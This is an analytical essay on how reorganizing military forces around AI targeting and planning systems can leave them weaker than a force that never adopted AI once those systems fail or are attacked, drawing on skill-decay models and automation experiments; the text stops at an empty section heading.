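# When Military Dependence on AI Leaves a Force Worse Off Than Without It

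## The claim and the terms it needs

A military force depends on artificial intelligence if, when its AI system stops working, it can no longer do some task about as well as it did before adopting AI. Armed forces already use AI software to sort intelligence, identify objects in imagery, nominate targets and draft plans, and some have begun to reorganize people and procedures around it. Critics argue that if an enemy defeats the software, a force that has reorganized this way may fight worse than if it had never adopted the software.

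Recent uses of AI make reorganizing appealing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, in which an AI system built courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to a commander. The system took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its solutions were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned and formatted the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, a commander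 who sees these numbers will wonder whether the planning section needs so many people.

### The comparison

The claim that dependence on AI can leave a force worse off compares three outcomes: how a force reorganized around an AI system performs when the system works, how that force performs when the system is defeated, and how a baseline force performs, meaning one with the same budget and mission that never reorganized around the system. The possibility that the AI will fail shows only that the reorganized force does worse without it than with it. This alone is not an argument against adopting the system, since armies keep radios even though radios also fail. The claim holds only if the reorganized force, with its AI defeated, performs worse than the baseline force. The size of that shortfall is the reversion loss.

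In a hypothetical targeting cell, 20 analysts work by hand to confirm that suspected targets are what they appear to be. Each confirms two targets a day. The force then adopts AI software and cuts the cell to five analysts, who together confirm 100 targets a day until the enemy disables the software.

| Cell | Analysts | Confirmed targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, never had AI | 20 | 40 |
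| Reorganized, AI working | 5 | 100 |
| Reorganized, AI defeated, manual skills intact | 5 | 10 |
| Reorganized, AI defeated, manual skills halved | 5 | 5 |
| Adopted AI but kept and drilled everyone, AI defeated | 20 | 40 |

The cell that kept its twenty analysts suffers the same software failure as the cell that cut them, but it ends up level with the baseline. So the reversion loss comes from what the force gave up when it adopted the software.

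Two complications make the real comparison harder than the one in the table. The first is money. The reorganized force saves fifteen salaries, and if it spent some of that money on interceptors or drones that work without the AI, those count in its favor even when the software is down. The cell that kept all twenty analysts also pays for the software, so under an equal budget it must have gone without something else.

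The other complication is that the enemy attacks the baseline force too. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that traditional centralized staffs are vulnerable to China's plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range strikes. Richards and Arrington note that a smaller staff also gives off a smaller electromagnetic signature, which makes it harder to find. In the example, five analysts with their skills intact outperform the baseline only if the attack spares them and removes more than three quarters of the larger cell's output. A missile strike on the command post could do that, but jamming or a network intrusion probably could not, because either would do less damage to the output of a cell that works by hand.

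### Three routes to a reversion loss

The cell can fall below its baseline through lost skill, lost people or bad planning assumptions, which differ most in how long a force needs to undo them. The recovery times given for each are estimated from the nature of the work, not measured.

Skill decay is the decline of a trained skill that people do not practise. The five remaining analysts used to confirm targets by hand all day. Now they read and approve the software's nominations, and after two years each can confirm one target a day by hand instead of two. David Guthrie, writing for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the institutional version of this "intellectual dependency", in which staff drift from analysis to approval until they are "validators rather than thinkers". He says explicitly that the danger is this atrophy, not malfunction. His worry is therefore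 wider than the claim about defeated systems, because a staff that has stopped thinking does worse even when the software runs well. He offers no measurements of military staff, though, and the speed of the decline has to be measured. Analysts who once had the skill can probably recover it in months of practice, but those who joined after the software arrived never learned it and need the whole original course.

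Redundancy means spare staff, equipment or channels that can take over when the main one fails. Even if the five remaining analysts drill every week and lose no skill, they can confirm only ten targets a day because fifteen colleagues have gone. Richards and Arrington point out that overlap among people helps a headquarters survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief in mid-crisis. The smaller cell is therefore also less able to absorb a casualty. Refilling the posts takes years, because the force has to recruit, vet and train people and then wait for them to gain experience. Kane and Chaudhry report that the security clearance alone keeps new machine-learning engineers from starting meaningful work for most of a year, and analysts who handle secret imagery need clearances too. If the fifteen only moved to other desks in the same force, a commander could call them back in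 days, but how much they could help would depend on whether they had kept in practice.

Richards and Arrington would limit the damage by making the deepest cuts among the people who produce information and sparing the experienced officers who can challenge it. In the example, that would keep the right five analysts. But senior analysts usually start out as junior ones who produce information, so the proposal leaves open where the next five would come from.

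Doctrine is a force's agreed principles and procedures for how it fights. Once the cell produces 100 targets a day, planners schedule aircraft, munitions and legal reviews around that number. When it drops to ten, strike aircraft are in the air without targets, and no current procedure explains how to ration ten targets among units that expected a hundred. Planners can also do this damage without enemy action, by trusting a vendor's performance figure. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. They concede that the gap may since have closed or reversed, but no one outside the program can tell. Doctrine is the fastest thing to repair, because a commander can order the old procedure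 back into force within days, provided somebody kept a copy and enough people can still follow it.

That is a large proviso. Five rusty analysts who follow the restored procedure confirm five targets a day. After months of practice they can confirm ten, but the cell needs new people to get back to forty. Kane and Chaudhry count Epic Fury's strikes over 38 days. In a campaign of that length, a force could fix its doctrine but little else.

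### Use, dependence and fallback

A force uses a system if it can still do the task without it at about its old standard, and depends on it if it cannot. The cell that kept and drilled its twenty analysts uses its AI, while the five-person cell depends on it. A force can become dependent without choosing to. An essay from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies describes a human tendency to doubt tools less and rely on them more as they become more capable. The degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it, can gradually increase with that trust. A cell could keep all twenty analysts and still become dependent if none of them ever worked by hand.

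Sometimes dependence is the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A manual fallback would add little, because even elite pilots in full practice do this worse than the computer. I would be careful about applying this example to targeting, because an enemy has little chance to interfere with a flight computer during the seconds of a launch, but anyone who can build a decoy can feed false information to a targeting system.

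A fallback is the people, equipment and procedures kept ready to do the task without the AI. Civilian firms make similar plans. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann describes a "minimum viable company", the set of assets and services that must come back online for operations to continue. A firm can usually expect its supplier to restore the service, but a force under attack may have to manage without it for the rest of the war. For the targeting cell, a fallback might be ten analysts who work by hand one day a week. This practice would maintain their skills, so they could confirm twenty targets a day after a failure, cutting the reversion loss from thirty to twenty. This fallback requires five more salaries and a fifth of everyone's working time.

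### Open and silent failure

In an open failure, users know the system is down, whereas in a silent failure it gives wrong output that looks normal. Amanda Collazzo, writing for the Modern War Institute, says the real difficulty for leaders who rely heavily on AI comes when it is "unavailable, compromised, or unable to adapt". Of these, only unavailability is reliably an open failure.

The numbers in the table are for an open failure, in which the screens go dark and the analysts start working by hand. In a silent failure, the cell keeps confirming 100 targets a day, but some of them are decoys or not military targets at all. A fallback does not help, because nobody knows to turn to it. The cell's protection is its analysts' ability to catch errors, which the reorganization has also reduced. On a ten-hour shift, an analyst used to spend five hours on each target and now has thirty minutes.

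An adversary can bring this about without touching the software, by feeding it decoy formations and spoofed signals. A headquarters that has cut too many human analysts may then, in the words of Richards and Arrington, "become very efficient at processing a corrupted picture of the battlefield". Decoys fool people too, so the baseline cell would also make mistakes, and it is unclear whether it would make fewer.

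AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports a medical experiment that makes this kind of comparison. Nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were most correct, the nurses did 53 to 67 percent better than they did unaided. The researchers found that the predictions could also make the nurses perform much worse. Nobody had cut the nurses' numbers or let their skills lapse, which suggests that a wrong system can make people perform worse than they would unaided before any of the three routes has had time to take effect.

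### Why attack differs from breakdown

Engineers measure reliability by counting how often a system fails in ordinary service. In early September 2026, ITPro reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours. A service that goes down for three hours a month is available 99.6 percent of the time, and if the outages fall at random, the chance that one coincides with the decisive hour of a battle is about 0.4 percent. But an enemy able to cause an outage will choose that hour, so the 99.6 percent figure is of almost no use to a commander.

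Ordinary breakdowns also tend to leave other units working. Suppose ten targeting cells each have a one percent chance of being down in a given hour, independently of one another. Two or more will be down together about 0.4 percent of the time. Otherwise, at most one is down and the rest can cover for it. If all ten run on the same model or the same network, an enemy who corrupts it disables all ten at once, leaving none to cover for the others. The September outages, which hit three companies together, show that independence can fail even in peacetime. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorized vendor of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That helps if units actually run different models, but much less if every model draws on the same sensors and communications.

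CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warns that general-purpose systems such as large language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries do not need to breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models underneath them. If he is right, an adversary could rehearse an attack in private on a closely related model and save it for wartime. Until then, the fielded system's record would probably look clean.

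The decision therefore depends on the defeat probability, which is the chance that the AI system is useless or misleading when the force most needs it. Peacetime failure rates are at best a rough lower bound on this probability. It may also rise with dependence, because an adversary gains more by attacking a system that a whole force relies on. This idea is central to Jacquelyn Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox.

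### Who makes the argument

The main current statement of the worry is Emelia Probasco's essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Probasco works, says the essay examines how the military's growing use of AI could affect decision-making and human judgment. Judging by that summary, the essay bears most directly on skill decay. So does Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), which treats worse human judgment as a greater danger of rapid adoption than autonomous weapons.

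Richards and Arrington come closest to the full claim. They warn that officers who no longer practise planning by hand may be unable to do it once the network is down or the data is corrupted, and they tie this risk to the removal of redundant staff. Yet they want smaller, AI-enabled headquarters, and they ask the Pentagon to test the idea in a pilot headquarters first. Samuel Canter's *Automating the Action Officer*, in War on the Rocks, also favors automating much staff work but warns that too much automation will atrophy critical thinking. Kane and Chaudhry object to early fielding, which means giving a system to operational units before testing has shown how it holds up under attack. They worry more about unidentified failures than about lost skills. None of these writers wants the military to do without AI, but they disagree with its enthusiasts about how to reorganize and how fast.

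The opposing view is that delay is the greater danger. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that once a major war begins it might be too late to make the needed changes, because full use of autonomous drones would require redesigned doctrine, force structures and training. The CSIS report adds that present staffs are already too slow for modern warfare. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, which calls for an "AI-first" force, rests on a similar judgment.

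## Theories of why a useful system can leave a force weaker when it fails

Advocates and critics of rapid adoption agree that AI can make a force more capable when the AI works. Schneider (2016), writing about digital networks rather than AI in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, argued that the changes that make a force more capable also make it easier to cripple. She called this the capability/vulnerability paradox.

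### From enabled to dependent

Schneider, a former Air Force officer, sorts militaries by how much they rely on digital technology. A digitally independent military uses almost none, and her examples are Cuba and Zimbabwe. A digitally enabled one fights better with the technology but can still fight without it. A digitally dependent one plans its campaigns around networks and has little ability to operate when they are down. In 2016 she placed most states in the enabled group and few, if any, in the dependent one, though she thought the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving toward dependence.

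Her main example is the fire control radar of the SA-3, an old surface-to-air missile. The original analog radar has a scope that is hard to read, so its crew needs long training. The digital upgrade has a clear display, takes in targets from headquarters and counters some jamming automatically. The advertised chance of a kill rises from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgrade also brings network links, software and outsourced hardware, which an enemy can attack. And because technicians no longer need to understand how the radar works, they may lose the ability to recognize a deception and override it. After a successful attack, they could then do worse than a crew with the old radar, whereas technicians who kept that ability might lose only the benefit of the upgrade.

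Schneider cites a real attack from 2007, when Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace and the air defenses did not react. Later reports suggested that Israel may have shut them down with a cyberattack.

Dependence becomes dangerous only when a force relies heavily on the technology and an enemy can exploit that reliance. A dependent force is still strong if its enemies cannot reach its networks. Schneider thought the second condition was largely met, because attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and each new networked weapon adds targets faster than defenses. She therefore considered it impossible to combine high capability with low vulnerability using current technology, and recommended settling for medium capability. She allowed that innovation could change this. If defenders have caught up, or if AI helps them more than it helps attackers, the case for giving up capability is much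 weaker.

### The incentive to strike first

Schneider's main worry is that dependence makes war more likely. Suppose a dependent state would beat a weaker rival 80 percent of the time if its networks survive the opening hours, but only 30 percent of the time if the rival hits them first. The rival then has a 20 percent chance of winning if it waits and a 70 percent chance if it strikes first. The stronger state knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. The two may go to war although neither wanted to. If the stronger state keeps enough manual procedures to win 60 percent of the time even after a first strike, the rival gains only 20 percentage points by striking first instead of 50.

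Evidence for Schneider's paradox does not necessarily show that a force would have done better without the technology. The incentive to strike comes from the drop in the dependent force's chance of winning, from 80 percent to 30. There is a reversion loss only if a force that had never digitized would have a better than 30 percent chance. If that force would win only 20 percent of such wars, the dependent force is better off even after the attack, but the crisis is still unstable.

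Schneider compares this dependence to dependence on oil. Internal combustion engines made armies and navies far more effective, but also dependent on a supply that others could cut. In 1941 an American embargo threatened to immobilize the Japanese navy, and Schneider says this was a major factor in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Oil also illustrates a reversion loss fairly clearly, since an oil-fired ship can't sail without oil, while an older coal-fired ship still can.

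The case shows that such a dependence can arise and that leaders can act on it, but not how often they do. Japan was already at war in China and had other reasons to expand, so oil does not fully explain the decision. War did break out in this case, so to learn whether dependence raises the risk, one would also have to count the states that relied on imported oil and did not attack anyone. Schneider later extended the comparison to other military revolutions, but she still concluded only that growing dependence on data *could* push states toward instability. The speed of the loss also differs, since Japan had months to watch its reserves fall, whereas a commander might lose a targeting system between one order and the next.

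Schneider recommends buying systems that also have manual modes, training people in back-up procedures and planning campaigns that do not depend on the network. She gives the example of the F-35 fighter's maintenance-tracking software, which a Navy team of hackers entered unnoticed. She warns that such an intrusion could ground a fleet if there were no manual records as a back-up. She acknowledges that old equipment is expensive to keep and that manual drills take time away from getting better with the digital system.

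### Why operators lose the skill they are kept for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, is entirely about the kind of skill loss that the radar technicians suffered, which is a small part of Schneider's argument. Designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that this arrangement takes away the practice people need to take over, and that they get less practice the more reliable the machine is.

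She lists what a person needs in order to take over, including manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Timing and fine control fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. He also needs more skill than normal operation would require, because something has usually gone wrong when he takes over.

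Operators also need to know how the process behaves. They learn this by acting and seeing the results, and recall it less easily if they seldom use it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She also described how operators need time to build a sense of the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over in seconds lacks that sense, even if he has kept up his manual skills.

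Watching for failures is also hard. When little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain, so a silent failure can develop without enemy action. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or using simulators if that isn't possible. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A budget officer who sees a good reliability record is likely to conclude that the system needs less.

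*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and adds that new users may never build the basic skills. Neither paper gives a rate of decline that a military planner could use. Bainbridge explains why a manual takeover will go worse than designers expect, but she does not claim that a plant with out-of-practice operators is worse than one that never automated.

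### Putting the human fallback into equations

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that has to decide how much of a task to leave to an AI system and how much to route through a worker. They describe the situation with four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Capability, α, is the share of tasks the AI completes correctly when it works.
- The failure probability, π, is the chance that the AI is unusable. Reliability is 1 − π.
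- Skill, s, is the share of tasks the worker completes correctly without the AI.
- Engagement, h, is how much of the work passes through the worker while the AI is running.

Leaving out the size of the workload and the price of each task, expected output in a period is

(1 − π) × [α + δh(s − α)] + πs

Here δ measures how strongly the worker's involvement changes the result. While the AI works, involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI pulls output down toward his own level. When the AI fails, he does the whole job and output equals his skill. The worker's skill in the next period is

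s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where γ is the rate at which idle workers lose skill and φ is the rate at which engaged workers learn. Multiplied out, the learning part is φhπ(1 − π)(α − s). It is zero if the AI never fails, because the worker never has to manage alone. It is also zero if the AI always fails, because then there is no good output to learn from.

A worker's skill holds steady when engagement, h, equals γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate. Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 in their illustrations. With those values, keeping the worker's skill from falling requires 86 percent engagement if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. The required engagement rises as the AI becomes more reliable, which is consistent with Bainbridge's irony.

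An example with one period of peace and one of war shows how this can affect an analyst. Unaided, she confirms 60 of every 100 targets correctly. The AI gets 90 right and fails 10 percent of the time, and δ is 0.2. In peacetime her commander can leave everything to the AI (h = 0) or engage her fully (h = 1). In wartime he leaves everything to the AI to maximize output. For comparison, an analyst who never had AI is assumed to stay at 60.

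| Correct targets per 100 | AI left alone in peacetime | Analyst fully engaged in peacetime | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime output | 87.0 | 81.6 | 60 |
| Unaided skill when war begins | 51.9 | 61.4 | 60 |
| Wartime output, AI fails 10% of the time | 86.2 | 87.1 | 60 |
| Wartime output, enemy disables the AI | 51.9 | 61.4 | 60 |

The peacetime figure of 87 is 90 percent of 90 plus 10 percent of 60. Full engagement lowers the AI's 90 to 84 and the peacetime figure to 81.6. An idle analyst loses 8.1 points of skill (0.9 × 0.3 × 30), and an engaged one gains about 1.4.

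If failures are random, keeping the analyst engaged loses 5.4 targets in peacetime and gains 0.9 in war, so a manager who counts targets will choose not to do it. If the enemy disables the AI, the idle analyst falls 8.1 points below an analyst who never had it, while the engaged analyst stays slightly above that level. If a wartime target is worth the same as a peacetime one, practice produces a net gain only when the chance of losing the AI in war exceeds 57 percent. If a wartime target is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to 5.7 percent.

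In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm also pays a more skilled worker a higher wage. The example leaves this out because military pay mostly follows rank and length of service.

### Why engagement can peak at intermediate reliability

In the version with a single employer, a more reliable AI never leads the firm to engage its workers more, and often leads it to engage them less, because the firm values their skill only as insurance against AI failures, which become rarer as reliability improves.

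The result changes when workers can choose between two employers that pay the same wage. A firm then also engages workers to attract them, because a job that builds skill raises their future pay. When the AI almost never fails, the job teaches too little to attract workers. As failures become more common, each hour of engagement teaches more, and firms offer more of it. Beyond some point, failures reduce the profit on each worker so much that attracting more workers is no longer worth the cost. In one illustration, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. The peak weakens or disappears when Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn only from watching a working AI or only from coping without it, rather than from both.

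An army is more like the single employer. Analysts and pilots can leave for civilian jobs when their contracts end, so there is some competition for them, but they cannot move to a rival army mid-tour for better practice. A commander is also unlikely to accept a targeting system that fails half the time so that his analysts learn more. The simpler result, that engagement tends to fall as the system improves, is therefore more relevant to armed forces.

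The model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, even if they stop practising, which fits military work badly. On this assumption, the human analysts who beat the Maven software in 2024 could have approved its output for years without getting worse at the job. Bainbridge's account of former experts suggests that their skill would have declined. The model also assumes that every failure is open and that the worker then takes over at once and at full skill.

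### How sensible choices add up to lasting loss

The commander in the example looks only one period ahead. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask what happens over many years when a decision-maker knows that AI use erodes skill and weighs that cost correctly. Their decision-maker chooses u, the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1. A worker's skill S drifts toward (1 − u) times her full potential, so an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up at half her potential. Output at any moment is

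(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

The first term is work done by hand. In the second term, a is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, b is how much more a skilled user gets out of it, and c reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Suppose potential, a, b and c all equal 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The best choice of u is then 0.125. The worker's output rises from 1 to 1.11 on the first day, then falls to 0.98, below its level before the AI arrived, as her skill settles at 0.875. The decision-maker foresees this and adopts the AI anyway, because the early gains outweigh the small permanent shortfall. Caosun and Aral call this a steady-state loss.

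For a force that might lose its AI, the unaided figure matters more. Without the AI, this worker produces 0.875, a reversion loss of 12.5 percent. If a better tool raises a to 1.5, the best u is 0.375 and output settles at 1.05, so adoption is a lasting success, but unaided skill falls to 0.625, a reversion loss of 37.5 percent. In this model the better tool leads to the larger reversion loss, even when adopting it was clearly right for a firm that can count on keeping it.

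Much of that comes from the assumption that skill falls in proportion to lost practice. On the same assumption, the ten analysts kept as a fallback, who work by hand one day a week, would fall to a fifth of their potential. Many skills probably survive on much less practice than that, but how much less would have to be measured.

A steady-state loss becomes what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap when the person who sets the level of AI use does not bear the consequences of the lost skill. The worker then ends up worse off over her career than if AI had never arrived. In their illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years sets the level of AI use, u, at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. Her skill settles at 75 percent of its potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86 percent under her own. Military officers often change posts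 every two or three years. A commander who pushes AI use gets the extra output during his own posting, while his successor inherits analysts whose skills have weakened.

The effects can also split a workforce. If a tool helps novices much more than experts, novices rely on it, learn less and then rely on it more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers whose skill starts below a third of their potential lose all of it, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. Such a split is most likely where expertise builds slowly. It would be a serious problem for the proposal to cut junior staff and keep experienced ones, because the few juniors who remain are likely to rely on the tool.

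Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find a similar split in a model without a planner. Their learner delegates more tasks when the AI has been doing better than she has, and fewer when it has been doing worse. Her skill grows with the tasks she keeps and shrinks with those she delegates. If her skill overtakes the AI's before she is delegating too much to keep improving, she stops delegating and goes on to master the task. Otherwise, she ends up delegating everything.

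A small difference in how much a learner delegates at the start can decide whether she gains mastery or loses her skill. In one example, the AI's skill is 0.5 and two learners both start at 0.4. When the equations are run with Huang and Vishnoi's default rates of adjustment, the learner who starts by delegating 10 percent of her tasks overtakes the AI and moves toward full mastery. The one who starts at 30 percent improves to about 0.43 and then declines toward zero, even though at every step she gives work to whichever does it better, herself or the AI. A more capable AI makes this decline more likely because it is harder to overtake.

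Huang and Vishnoi's model somewhat favors working without AI. Every learner without AI eventually reaches perfect skill, so an imperfect AI must look worse in the long run. Many real analysts stop improving well short of perfect skill, and they might do better by permanently delegating to a good system, as long as it stays available.

People can also do worse without forgetting anything. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that making an AI better but still unreliable can lead people to put in less effort, which under some conditions lowers expected output more than the improvement raises it. A force that drills its analysts regularly could therefore still get worse results during ordinary operations, when they relax because the system is usually right.

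### When an enemy chooses the moment

Singh and colleagues' model uses the same failure probability to determine how often workers practise without the AI and how often they are needed. It also assumes that the AI never becomes less reliable from one period to the next, which is reasonable for a commercial product that keeps improving. Neither assumption holds if an enemy saves an attack for wartime, because the AI then becomes less reliable than it was when workers were practising.

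Higher peacetime reliability does damage mainly by changing the planner's decision about practice. In the example, cutting peacetime failures from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the idle analyst's final skill only from 51.9 to 51.1. But a planner who takes 1 percent as the wartime risk sees almost no benefit from practice and cancels it. Huang and Vishnoi's learner makes the same mistake because she decides how much to rely on the AI based on its record so far. The enemy may also respond to the dependence itself, which matters when deciding whether to field a system early.

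Firms face market pressure to correct their dependence on AI, which armies do not. If a software company's AI fails and nobody on staff can read the code, customers complain that week, and a competitor that kept its engineers in practice may take the business. This correction is imperfect, as Caosun and Aral's short-term manager shows, but it does happen. An army can go decades without fighting a capable enemy, and its daily work may never reveal that its analysts can no longer work without AI.

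Armies have a large advantage, though, that the models of firms leave out. A firm gives up revenue when it makes people work by hand, while a targeting cell in peacetime gives up little except training time, and practising for rare events is most of what a peacetime army does. An army can order units to switch the system off for a week. With the numbers in the example, an army that expects attacks on its AI should engage its analysts far more than a firm would. It may not, because commanders rotate, exercises reward speed and the system looks reliable. The theory gives no way of knowing which of these tendencies will be stronger.

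The models also probably understate the losses that come from smaller staffs and from doctrine, because they include neither. They track the skill of individual workers, but the targeting cell that shrank from 20 analysts to five lost most of its fallback capacity by losing people. Without doctrine, the models can't account for strike aircraft already in the air when the target list runs out.

These theories could easily overstate how much lost skill weakens a force. All the worked cases use illustrative parameter values, and Huang and Vishnoi say their model is not calibrated to human behavior. Surveys that compare heavy and light users of AI at a single moment cannot supply the actual rates at which skill changes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that such evidence does not establish that anyone's skill has declined, since people with weaker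 skills may use AI more. The size of the loss depends heavily on those rates. If idle analysts lose skill at a tenth of the assumed rate, the analyst in the example goes to war at 59.2 instead of 51.9, and her reversion loss is less than one target in a hundred.

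## Experiments on people whose automated aid fails or is taken away

Experiments can supply some of what the models had to assume. Researchers give one group an automated aid, take it away or let it give wrong answers, and compare that group with people who had less help or none. If they assign the aid at random, any later difference between the groups is probably due to the aid rather than to the kind of person who likes using one. However, the recent trials last about an hour or less, and few participants in any of these experiments do the task for a living.

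### The lumberjack effect

Many older experiments, on aids such as autopilots and fault alarms, tested whether people cope worse with a failure if the aid had been doing more of the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that people do. They base this on a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

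The meta-analysis ranks the versions of an aid within each experiment by degree of automation. It divides work on a problem into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An aid ranks higher if it covers a later stage or does more of the work within a stage, and working entirely by hand ranks lowest. In targeting, software that points out a moving vehicle would rank below software that also identifies it as a missile launcher. Software that also recommends a strike would rank above both.

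The meta-analysis also ranks the results. One version counts as better than another only if the difference is statistically significant; otherwise, they tie. The most important measures are performance while the aid works and return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do by hand after the aid breaks down completely. The meta-analysis also covers workload and situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. Each measure is summarized by a rank correlation, which is 1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every step goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

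| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the direction of the trade-off but not its size, because each experiment contributes only an ordering. A correlation of −0.34 could come from small losses or disastrous ones. The average also combines differing results, since return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of the nine experiments but held steady or improved in the other four.

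The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared aids that only interpret information with aids that also choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for performance while the aid worked and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. If this holds up, it matters a lot to armed forces, because software that labels vehicles in imagery only interprets information, while software that ranks targets also helps choose an action. But only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

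One of the two is the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One group diagnosed and repaired the faults by hand. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had one that also listed the repairs, and a fourth had one that also carried them out once the student confirmed its plan. While the aids worked, students who had one did better than those who didn't. When the aids broke down, students who had used the most automated version had trouble working by hand.

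An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on essentially the same task, had suggested the opposite. People whose aid carried out the repairs itself did better after a breakdown than people whose aid only recommended them, apparently because the first group had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the versions and that practice affected the results. Still, it seems plausible that the damage depends on what people do with the time an aid saves them, and the five-person targeting cell spends that time on more targets.

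### Whether it applies to professionals

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four along with one of their own, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. They found little sign of the trade-off in these five experiments, and in their own, situation awareness improved with more automation. They conclude that the predictions may suit simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on them.

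They also doubt that real automation can be ranked. Several airlines once wrote policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ordered from least to most automated. Command software with many separate functions would probably be hard to rank for the same reason.

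The five experiments are weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than they look. Only one, with air traffic controllers, has a result for return-to-manual performance, and it shows no effect. The other four do not show how professionals cope when they have to take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the prediction directly with expert operators. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that the aid, a computerized system that guided operators through tests of the plant's pressure-relief equipment, kept working throughout. The failure was a valve that did not close. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, just as working software should help analysts when an enemy moves its launchers. The experiment therefore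 shows little about operators who lose the aid.

The reply lists other weaknesses. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the operators gained anything that they might then lose. Its test of situation awareness covered which plant readings were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, but not their current values. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern.

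The reply seems right on the central point, but it only removes a counterexample. It adds no evidence that professionals suffer the effect, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call that an open question. Even showing that professionals do suffer it would not be enough to establish a reversion loss, because most of the studies compare more automation with less and don't include crews that never had any.

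### Trials that take AI away

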